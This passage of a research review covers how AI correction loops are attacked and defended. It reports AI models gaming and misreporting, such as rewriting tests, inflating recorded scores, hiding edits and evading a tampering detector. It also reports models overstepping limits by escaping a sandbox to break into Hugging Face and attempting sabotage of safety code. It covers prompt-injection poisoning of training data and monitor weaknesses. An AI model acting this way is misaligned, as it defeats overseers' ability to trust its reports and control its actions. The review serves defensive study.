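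The system trains each new version from the same starting model on all the examples it has kept. Developers can easily discard a bad update by returning to the previous version. But if nobody notices the poisoned examples, they stay in the collection and affect later versions too.

### Defences against an attacker who adapts

A defence that stops a fixed attack may fail once the attacker knows how it works. Huang and colleagues tested two defences for Rapid Response, both against attacks written in advance. In the first, a language model inspected each example before another model wrote variants of it. The inspecting model missed 10.3% of the hostile examples and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At that miss rate, an attacker who needs 18 hostile examples in the training process would have to submit about 175, provided the developers didn't block the source after the first few. The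 inspecting model missed 24.1% of the hostile examples aimed at software-repair tasks.

The second defence worked better. It used Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore prompt injections, to write the variants, which cut false alarms on law questions from 98% to zero. Huang and colleagues expect a stronger attacker to get past this defence, since other researchers have already broken SecAlign with attacks designed for it.

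Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, provide further evidence of this weakness. They trained a separate attacking model against each defended agent, so the attacks improved as the model learned what worked. By the end of training, the attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time against a smaller version of Meta SecAlign. These attacks aimed to make an agent carry out a planted instruction rather than write false training data, but resisting either attack depends on the same ability to ignore instructions in untrusted text.

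That study's new method trains agents on their own failures. The researchers insert hostile instructions into records of ordinary tasks and let the agent propose its next action several times. A stronger model then compares these proposals with the correct action and explains what could go wrong. The agent learns to produce both the explanation and the correct action. An attacker trained specifically to beat the resulting agents had a final success rate below 20%. When the researchers left out the comparison with the agent's own mistakes, the rate for one model rose from 17% to 65%.

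This is the clearest test of a defence against an adapting attacker, but the attacker acted only after training had ended. The researchers created all the failures themselves, so no outsider could poison them. A company that trained on failures from real customers would learn about attacks its own staff had not imagined, but it would also give attackers a way to poison the training data. Wang and colleagues did not test this approach.

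*WAPP* tested a simulated attacker who adapted to some of the firewall's defences during training. The firewall learns a rule only from traffic that comes from at least 50 addresses and spans at least 12 hours, so the attacker used 60 addresses and continued for longer than 12 hours. The attack still failed because of the 90% rule. This result supports requiring a pattern to be common before a filter accepts it, at least for fields where legitimate entries look much alike.

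## Reward tampering by the system being trained

A model in training can raise its reward by changing the process that produces the reward, if the software it works in lets it reach the tests, the grader or the recorded score. The model is already part of the correction loop, whereas people who poison a filter have to get their material into the filter's training data from outside.

### Hacking, tampering and copying

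In Lambert's Fibonacci example, an agent that stores the three expected answers is reward hacking, while one that edits the test file so that any output passes is reward tampering. An agent that copies a finished solution from elsewhere on the computer is also cheating, although the tests are intact and the function works.

Each kind of cheating needs a different remedy. More thorough tests expose stored answers but don't stop an agent that can edit the tests. Locking the test file prevents editing but not copying. Many studies call all three "reward hacking" or "cheating", so a high rate of cheating may include very little tampering.

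### What an agent can change, and when it pays

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe three ways an agent can tamper with its reward. It can change the reward function, the program that converts information about the world into a score. If that program learns from people, the agent can influence the feedback that trains it, for example by avoiding someone who would correct it. The agent can also falsify the program's inputs. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, and then stop driving.

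Everitt and colleagues study when an agent gains from tampering, using a small simulated world in which the agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, so the reward function gives 1 point for each diamond in the area and subtracts 1 for each rock. The agent can also change the settings of this function. With two diamonds and three rocks, it can earn at most 2 points under the original settings, but it could earn 5 if it changed them so that each rock also earned a point.

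| Plan | Score the agent would receive | Score under the current function |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the settings alone and move the diamonds | 2 | 2 |
| Make rocks worth +1 and move everything | 5 | −1 |

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximises the score it will receive, so the second plan is better for it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007, which Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimisation. The agent judges every plan by the reward function in force when it makes the plan. In symbols, an agent planning at time *k* maximises

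Σ R(S*ₜ*; Θ*ₖ*) instead of Σ R(S*ₜ*; Θ*ₜ*),

where S*ₜ* is the state of the world at a later time *t* and Θ stands for the settings of the reward function. Changing the settings no longer helps, because the agent still counts each rock in the goal area as a loss.

Having an agent judge its plans by its current reward function removes the incentive to replace that function with a more generous one, but it can create an incentive to protect a bad one. Suppose the function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds, and the user will correct it if the agent passes by. After the correction, the agent would gather two diamonds, which is worth −2 under the current function. Avoiding the user and gathering three rocks is worth 3, so an agent that foresees this will avoid the correction.

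In a variant of the design, the agent ignores the effect of corrections when it plans. It expects to gather three rocks whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to avoid the user. If the direct route goes past the user, the agent takes it, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. But this agent also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental damage.

Both versions leave the reward function's inputs open to tampering. If the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens, even a correct and unchanged reward function will count them as diamonds. Everitt and colleagues suggest calculating the reward from the agent's own beliefs about where the diamonds are. The agent needs accurate beliefs to plan, and pictures on the lens do not change those beliefs if it remembers putting them there. This works only if the reward function can interpret the beliefs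 correctly, which may be difficult when they are patterns of numbers inside a neural network.

Another design treats the user's wishes as an unknown fact and feedback as evidence about it. Falsified evidence is useless to such an agent, but the agent may have an incentive to collect more evidence by unacceptable means, such as interrogating the user. If its designers misjudge how people give feedback, the agent may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

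These results depend on assumptions that may not hold in practice. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect the function, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The designs also don't prevent ordinary reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a badly written reward function without changing it.

### Asking about a different action

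Current-reward-function optimisation suits an agent that predicts the results of its plans and scores them. Language models usually learn more directly, because training strengthens whatever behaviour preceded a high score. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a defence designed for this kind of learning.

Decoupled approval trains an agent on a supervisor's ratings of actions, which already take each action's later consequences into account. In ordinary training, the agent takes an action and receives a rating of that same action. If the action corrupts the rating by inflating it, training makes the action more likely. Under decoupled approval, the agent chooses two actions independently, using the same probabilities for both. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. Training then adjusts only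 the probability of the rated action.

Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the rating returned. The agent currently chooses each action half the time. The table shows the average rating each action receives.

| Action rated | Ordinary training | Decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Tamper | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

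With decoupling, the agent tampers half the time no matter which action it asks about, so both ratings rise by an average of 5 and working keeps its true lead of one point.

The general argument concerns the policy gradient, a common training rule. This rule multiplies the observed rating by *g*(*k*), the direction in which the model's weights must move to make action *k* more likely. If *d*(*k*) is the true rating and *c* the corruption, the average update is

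E[(*d*(*k*) + *c*)*g*(*k*)] = E[*d*(*k*)*g*(*k*)] + E[*c*] × E[*g*(*k*)].

The corruption depends on the action taken, which is independent of *k*, so it splits off into a separate term. That term is zero because *g*(*k*) averages to zero over the agent's own choices. The probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so making one more likely makes others less likely, and the effects cancel out. The remaining term is the update that honest feedback would have given. This holds only on average, and a single update can still reinforce tampering by chance.

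The proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. Rewriting a test file so that everything passes violates this assumption because it replaces the score instead of adding to it. If the agent in the example did this in a share *q* of its steps, and every rating in those steps became 1, working would keep a lead of 1 − *q*. Training would still favour work, but more weakly, and the agent would learn nothing from it if the change to the tests were permanent.

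The method can fail completely if an action specifically raises its own ratings. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising. One example is altering a grader so that it approves of the alteration. They suspect that the method may still work if such actions are rare enough at each step, but they did not prove it. The supervisor must also accurately rate actions that the agent never carries out, which is harder than judging a visible result.

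They tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The world stored feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or carry. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
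| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval led to no more tampering than secure rewards, under which the agent still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes. Much of the improvement came from approval itself, because an agent that maximises approval one step at a time has no reason to set up later opportunities to tamper, though it still takes those it encounters. In a second version of the experiment with a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

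Penalising an agent for detected tampering also rewards tampering that goes undetected. The detector had recognised every case of tampering by an earlier agent, but the agent trained against it learned to tamper undetected in 46% of episodes.

The approval ratings in these experiments came from a network that had learned from the true rewards, so the results do not show whether people could supply ratings of the same quality. Training also took about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate individually.

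### Language models that learned to tamper

Anthropic researchers showed in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) that a language model trained on milder misbehaviour could go on to tamper with its own reward. They trained the model on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, beginning with flattery about politics and progressing to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then tested it on a task that was not part of the training, in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14%), and in seven of these it also changed the tests that might have exposed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never edited the reward code in 100,000 trials. Retraining the model not to flatter reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

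The rate was very low, and the researchers had built the tasks to encourage cheating. A later Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025), used real coding tasks from the company's training. The researchers taught a model ways of cheating, some of which interfered with the test program, and then trained it on tasks where those methods were known to work. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated tests. When asked to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time.

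One remedy in that study, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to cheat, but it no longer learns that cheating means defying its instructions. This reduced the other misconduct by 75% to 90%, even though the model cheated on nearly every task. Inoculation limits the spread to other misconduct but does not protect the reward, so developers still need to secure the tests. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), another Anthropic study found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

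Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tracked how tampering develops during training. They gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, medium and hard programming problems and permission to change the function that ran the tests. The instructions did not suggest using this permission.

From the first training steps, both models tried rewriting the tests, but this mostly failed because the new tests still contained checks that the models' own programs could not pass. After about ten steps they turned to solving the problems honestly, with little success. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time removing any real check. Each model followed this pattern in all five repetitions.

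By the end of training, Phi tampered on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%. Without access to the tests, Phi solved 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without the permission. Because Phi learned to tamper, it did not learn most of the problem-solving it would otherwise have learned.

Models seem to return to tampering when honest solutions earn them too little reward. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi kept solving them honestly, but the weaker Llama still went back to tampering. Limiting the number of correct solutions that counted towards each update made both models return to tampering sooner. Similarly, when a model can't solve a problem, an empty reply that fools a judge earns more reward than an honest attempt.

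To counter this, Wu and Tang looked for a pattern in the models' internal activity that distinguishes sentences about taking shortcuts from similar sentences about honest work. They then reduced the reward for attempts in which this pattern was unusually strong. Tampering fell to 24.9% of attempts for Phi and 15.1% for Llama, and Phi's success rate without access to the tests recovered to 12.0%. A penalty from an outside AI judge was somewhat less effective, with tampering at 31.6% and 23.6%. The models are small, and Phi's tampering rate was still high. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler than changing the training.

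### How often agents cheat now

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, directly counted one kind of tampering in a system for training coding agents. Before adding defences, they recorded edits to test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases. Some of these edits may have been innocent, since programmers often update tests when they change a program, but the edits can change the reward whatever the agent's reason for making them.

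The agents also took shortcuts without changing the tests. They read the project's stored history, which could contain the official solution, in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases, and downloaded the official solution in 1.9%. In another 2.5% of cases, the grading program itself inserted the official solution before running the tests, so the agent was not at fault.

Du and colleagues withhold the tests from the agent until grading and undo any edits to test files. They also hide the project history while the agent works and restrict its internet access through a separate program that it cannot modify. With these defences in place, training raised a model's success rate on a standard set of programming problems from 64.0% to 70.4% with one type of agent software. Du and colleagues do not report how often agents still attempted the shortcuts, and they warn that the defences cover only the failures they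 had observed.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, studied models' attempts to cheat by finding the answer. Nine models worked on 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, with three tries at each. The models could read files but not change them, so they could not tamper with the tests. They also had no internet access and worked in copies of the projects from which Gui had removed the solutions, so they could not find an answer by cheating.

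On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one of eight models tried to find the answer. Gui sorts the attempts into searches for later versions of the project, searches of deleted or hidden records, and searches of the rest of the computer. More models tended to make such attempts on harder tasks. A ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, served as a baseline. Its only flagged behaviour was inspecting installed software while repairing a build system, which Gui regards as ordinary engineering.

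Gui concludes that the models learned these searches from earlier training tasks that contained the answers. This is plausible, but Gui did not train any models to test it. The results are also weak evidence of how often these models cheat in everyday work, because Gui chose hard tasks and counted some searches that could have had honest purposes.

Broader measurements count tampering together with other misconduct. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested models on cybersecurity tasks and counted any forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates for individual models over 475 runs each. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists tactics that included searching online for solutions, attacking systems outside the test and probing the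 evaluation software for answers. Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check, because they did not always admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the tracker's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, but also crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, which was a serious failure but did not change how anyone measured the agent's work.

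| Source | What it counts | Is it tampering? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Edits to test files | Yes, though some may be innocent | 2.4% to 19.4% of cases |
| Gui | Attempts to find the answer | No | Seen on 18 of 20 hard tasks |
| AISI | Forbidden or out-of-scope shortcuts | Mixed | 9.1% to 14.1% for four models |
| Gray Swan | Scorer tampering, self-defeating shortcuts and crossed boundaries | Mixed | 0.8% to 62.8%, depending on the model |

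Only the figure for edited test files measures tampering separately. Gray Swan's range shows how much models differ on the same scenarios, but a model with a rate of 62.8% may rarely have tampered with the scorer.

### Agents that rewrite their own program

Some agents improve by rewriting their harness, the program that runs the model, gives it tools and records its results. The harness often contains the code that tests each new version and decides which to keep. An agent that can edit the whole harness has many more opportunities to tamper than one that can only edit a test file.

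*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examined records that the developers of five systems had published. In one example, a long and mostly harmless code change included two lines that replaced the measured accuracy with a perfect score before the program saved the result. Anyone who read only the saved result would have seen a great improvement.

They classify each suspicious edit by the part of the process it affects and by the requirement it breaks. The five parts are running a new version, evaluating it, selecting which version to keep, recording results, and passing material on to later versions. The requirements are that

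- measurements are valid,
- records match what happened,
- the agent follows the set procedure,
- it stays within its permissions,
- protected files remain intact,
- the sources of results are correct, and
- nothing required is missing.

The false accuracy score affects recording and breaks the requirement that records match what happened.

This definition of tampering covers more than changes to the reward. It also includes unauthorised access and missing components, and an edit can count even if it did not raise the score or the agent did not intend any harm. The table gives the results of an audit by GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively cheap model. Each iteration is one round in which a system changed its own program.

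| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

ScientistOne, a research system, is a borderline case because it changes its working files rather than its own harness. In HyperAgents and DGM, the best agent after 80 to 100 iterations still contained some edits from the first ten. Each new version inherits its predecessor's code, so an early edit remains until a later one removes it. If an early edit inflates the score, selection will favour the versions that contain it.

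The auditor's errors make these percentages uncertain. To measure these errors, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol insert pairs of edits into real changes. Each pair had one harmful and one harmless edit, at the same place and with the same apparent purpose. Luna found 74.9% of the harmful edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones as tampering.

Even a low error rate per edit can produce many false findings in a long change. If a change contained ten harmless edits like those in the test, and Luna judged each one independently, it would have a 48% chance of flagging at least one. Most real edits probably look less suspicious than the harmless edits in the test, so the true risk may be much lower. Luna also missed a quarter of the harmful edits, which could lead it to undercount tampering. The results are good evidence that harmful edits occur and persist, but not that a particular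 system tampered in exactly 73.6% of its iterations.

The breakdown by category is even less certain, because Luna assigned only 40.2% of the inserted harmful edits to the right part of the process (edits it missed count as errors). The audit found that HyperAgents mostly altered evaluation while DGM more often altered records, but some of that difference may come from misclassification.

The two most expensive auditors found more harmful edits than Luna but also raised more false alarms. Some others cost more than Luna and found fewer. GPT-5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the harmful edits and flagged 9.3% of the harmless ones, at about 30 times Luna's cost. A small model trained for the task found 83.4% of the harmful edits but flagged 81.2% of the harmless ones, which makes it nearly useless without a second check.

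### Whether stronger models tamper more

Everitt and colleagues expected tampering to become more common as agents became more capable. An agent that can't find the reward program can't change it, but the incentive to tamper remains as its abilities grow. Wu and Tang's models fit this account in one respect, since they tried to tamper from the start but had to learn how to succeed.

Recent comparisons suggest that training affects whether models try to cheat more than capability does. AISI found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and attributed the differences largely to training methods, including training meant to align the model with human intentions. In Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in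 62.8%.

Greater capability can reduce a model's incentive to tamper, because a model that solves most of its tasks gains little by it, as was the case for Phi on the easier problems. But developers tend to give stronger models harder tasks, on which honest success is again rare. Gui found more attempts to find the answer on harder tasks, which suggests that a low rate of tampering on routine work may not carry over to the most difficult work.

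Some recent models are also exceptions. Forkast reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested before. AISI measured a rate of 12.6% for the same model, between those of its two predecessors. The organisations used different tasks and definitions, so a model's place in one ranking is weak evidence of its place in another.

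Stronger models can do more damage when they try to cheat, even if they don't try more often than weaker ones. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test, as InternetUA reports. A weaker model with the same tendency would probably have failed. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, describes a similar concern about AISI's results, that future models may learn more effective ways to cheat even if they don't cheat more often.

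More effective cheating may also be harder to detect, so measured rates could fall while the real rate does not. For example, the apple-collecting agent learned to evade its detector. The low rates of recent models are therefore most convincing where testers can establish what happened without relying on the model's own account or on a detector the model was trained against.

A low rate of cheating before training may also rise during training. At 0.8%, an agent would cheat about 800 times in 100,000 training attempts. If cheating sometimes changed the reward, training would strengthen the behaviour. Training had a similar effect on a planted habit of consulting an attacker's server, which was rare at first but came to occur on nearly every question.

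## Designing correction loops that resist manipulation

Nobody can use feedback to manipulate or correct a system that ignores it. Any system that accepts feedback will accept some false corrections, and measures that block these will usually block some true ones too.

### The price of accepting corrections

Suppose 90% of a model's answers are right, and an honest critic flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the critic flags 80 wrong ones and 90 right ones, so a flagged answer has a 47% chance of being wrong.

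Now suppose a fifth of the critics are hostile and flag every right answer but no wrong one. If each answer goes to one randomly chosen critic, the 1,000 answers receive 64 true flags and 252 false ones. The hostile critics produce more than half of the flags, and the chance that a flagged answer is wrong falls to 20%.

A flagged answer is still more likely to be wrong than one picked at random, which has only a 10% chance of being wrong. A system that checks flagged answers more carefully would therefore find errors faster than by checking at random, but replacing every flagged answer would do a lot of damage. The flags would become worthless if about 41% of the critics were hostile.

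The system could also act only when several critics all flag the same answer. The table shows the effect if the critics make their mistakes independently.

| Critics who must all flag the answer | Errors caught, all critics honest | Chance a flagged answer is wrong, all honest | Errors caught, a fifth hostile | Chance a flagged answer is wrong, a fifth hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 47% | 64% | 20% |
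| 2 | 64% | 88% | 41% | 37% |
| 3 | 51% | 98% | 26% | 57% |

With three critics, a flagged answer is again more likely to be wrong than right, despite the hostile minority. But the system now misses 74% of the errors, and it would miss about half even if every critic were honest. Statistical defences against poisoned labels have a similar drawback when they discount true labels along with false ones.

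*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves a harsher version of this trade-off for *k* raters who have different preferences and may misreport them to steer the model. Under one existing training method, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that matters to nobody. However, a method under which no rater can ever gain by lying achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the average benefit of the best policy, or a tenth with ten raters.

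The proof relies on a result from voting theory. A voting rule that never rewards lying must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, and either kind of rule can serve most people badly. With additional assumptions, the researchers' median-based method makes lying almost useless and approaches the best policy as the numbers of raters and labels grow. The trade-off is therefore least severe where a developer can collect plenty of feedback.

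### Keeping the grader out of reach

A developer can avoid part of the trade-off by preventing the system being corrected from changing its own grade. Many tests of AI agents lack this protection. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an auditing agent called BenchJack and used it on ten popular benchmarks. It found 219 flaws and obtained near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a single task. In one recurring flaw, the agent being tested and the grader shared an environment, so the grader relied on files or output that the agent could change.

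The researchers then alternated between attacking and repairing four of the benchmarks. The share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit fell from nearly 100% to under 10%. They chose benchmarks without fatal design flaws, so the result doesn't show that repairs would work on a benchmark whose basic design is unsound.

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller set of safeguards for a benchmark of 60 software-engineering tasks. A language model grades each attempt in the same container (an isolated software environment) that the agent used. While the agent works, it can contact only the service that runs its model, and the project contains no history where it could find a solution. The benchmark software copies the grading criteria into the container only after the agent finishes.

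Before grading, the software stops any programs the agent left running. It records the agent's changes without relying on the project's version-control settings, which the agent could have altered to hide an edit. The grader ignores instruction files left in the workspace. It receives test results as evidence, along with the agent's changes, so it can check whether the agent rewrote a test. Markers separate this evidence from the grader's instructions in case the agent has made its output look like an instruction.

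The software takes the final grade directly from the grader's output because the agent could have tampered with a results file. It also compares the grading program with its official release and records warning signs, such as altered system packages. Heiner and colleagues don't report testing these safeguards against a deliberate attack. Grading on a separate machine would make several of the safeguards unnecessary, though the grader would still have to read and run the agent's work.

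*Multi-step SWE* (2026), another coding benchmark, adds protection against faked results. Its grader rebuilds the program from the agent's source code instead of running one the agent built. For tasks about making code faster, it creates new inputs at grading time, so stored answers are useless. If the tests fail to run, the agent receives no reward, so it gains nothing by crashing them.

Isolation also deprives the agent of useful feedback. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measured this with programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but agents did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Letting agents read but not edit the tests restored their honest performance, but still allowed other kinds of cheating, such as writing code that treats the tested inputs as special cases.

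Repeated feedback involved a similar tradeoff. Allowing several submissions raised the models' average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised their average cheating rate on impossible ones from 33% to 38%. Giving agents a way to stop and report a faulty task involved less of a tradeoff. It lowered the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 54% to 9%, though it helped much less with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

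Detecting cheating afterwards was less reliable than preventing it. On the more complex tasks, AI monitors caught only 42% to 65% of successful cheats. Where a developer can't prevent an agent's actions from influencing its feedback, decoupled approval can at least reduce the agent's incentive to corrupt that feedback.

### Checks that run or recompute

A persuasive critic may convince a model that a correct sum is wrong, but its arguments can't change what a calculator returns. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) built a loop in which only an outside program can accept an answer, regardless of how the model rates its own work. The program also logs every request, response and test result.

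In a test on 50 short text adventures, with up to four attempts at each, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights won 14 games (28%) when it received only a bare error message. It won 36 (72%) when the program checking its plans also reported where the plan had failed, what the failed command was and which commands were possible at that point. Most of the gain came from the list of possible commands. Exact checks can therefore give a model reliable information to act on, as well as reject bad work.

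Feedback can't fix an error that the check doesn't test for. In a small programming experiment, Ray and Goyal gave the loop one visible test for each of 15 tasks. The Qwen model's first answers passed all 15, so the loop triggered no corrections, even though one answer contained an error that only the hidden tests revealed.

Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, measured false alarms and missed errors in a commercial system that edits spreadsheets. After each edit, a separate program recalculates every formula, and a small model compares the results with the task. In 397 tasks, this checker flagged eight spreadsheets, all of them wrong, and the system repaired six. The checker missed 32 other errors. The study comes from the company that makes the system.

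Such a checker helps only if the system repairs more errors than it introduces. The spreadsheet system repaired six errors, but 357 spreadsheets were already correct, so an attacker who made it introduce errors into six of those (1.7%) would cancel the benefit.

Programs that check results also have flaws. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* notes that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, has too few tests, and that another benchmark counted empty responses as successes. Even a sound check is useless if nothing acts on it. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, Wang (2026) cut the success rate of attacks on agents' plans from 48.3% to 10.8% by making the agents stop at warnings they had previously only logged.

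### Critics that make different mistakes

Many qualities, such as the clarity of an explanation, leave a developer with opinions as the only available check. Asking more critics then helps only if they make different mistakes. If the average correlation between their errors is ρ, a panel of *n* critics is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine leading models from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes when they judged how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and at that level even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. More sophisticated ways of counting the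 votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three models equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

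Using leading models from different companies didn't reduce shared errors. Their errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for models from the same company. Similar training does seem to increase shared errors in some cases. Two versions of a Qwen judge that differed only in their random training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The study doesn't establish why the leading models share so many errors.

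Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a set of safety questions, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. A developer may therefore have to accept more ordinary mistakes to guard against errors the models share.

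The average correlation can also hide a weakness. If a few judges are wrong together on one kind of case, the average can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to look for both patterns.

A model should not be the only critic of its own work. When Dastidar had the model that edited the spreadsheets also compare the results, the number of repaired tasks fell from six to two. This evidence is weak because it comes from single runs, and the usual checker was specially trained for the job as well as separate. When the critics are human, assigning raters by a neutral rule helps prevent an organiser from choosing a panel with a shared bias.

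### Controlling each update

Some false corrections will pass every critic. Requiring each new version of the system to pass a test on a fixed reference set before release gives the developer another chance to catch them. The set consists of questions or tasks whose answers trusted people have confirmed, and neither user feedback nor the model can change it.

The overall score on a test set can hide a narrow attack. Suppose the set has 20 questions on each of 100 subjects, and the current model gets 90% right on every subject. An attacker poisons one subject, cutting its accuracy to 10%. In the same update, legitimate corrections raise average accuracy on the other 99 subjects to 91%. The overall score rises from 90% to 90.2%, so the poisoned version looks like an improvement.

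Separate scores for each subject would expose this attack, because the model now gets only two of the 20 questions on the poisoned subject right. A subtler attack might reduce accuracy there from 90% to 70%, or 14 right answers out of 20. The model would score that low on an unaffected subject about 1% of the time by chance. With 100 subjects, the developer should expect about one false alarm per update. Retesting the suspicious subjects with new questions would usually distinguish real drops from chance, but it takes time and uses up trusted questions.

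Developers also need to measure a checker's false positive and false negative rates separately for each group. If 5% of answers are wrong, a checker that approves everything is right 95% of the time but misses every error. An average false positive rate can be equally misleading, as with the poisoned filter that blocked law questions. The same principle applies to testing a single rule before an agent stores it in memory.

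Delaying a correction gives the developer time to look for such problems and to see whether independent sources support it. The developer can first run the new version alongside the old one without using the new version's results, as the company in Dastidar's study does with its small checking models. The developer may then release the new version to a few users.

Releasing a correction to a small share of users first limits the damage an attacker can do, but it also provides less evidence of an attack. If a service handles 10 million requests a day and one in 10,000 concerns the attacker's subject, a release to 1% of users produces about ten relevant requests a day, so the developer might expand the release before anyone complains. A gradual release also delays valid corrections, which is especially harmful when a safety filter needs to block a new attack quickly.

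If poisoned corrections get through, the developer needs to know where each correction came from and which versions of the model it affected. Suppose a developer updates a model every week and discovers in week eight that one account has been submitting poisoned corrections since week three. Restoring the version from week two removes their effect, but it also discards six weeks of honest corrections. With complete records, the developer can restore that version and retrain it on everything except that account's corrections. This takes storage and computing time, and users may object to long-term records of their feedback.

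### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A correction loop can pass its tests and still learn the wrong thing. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI caused this accidentally by changing its own training process, and nobody is known to have manipulated the ratings.

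The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

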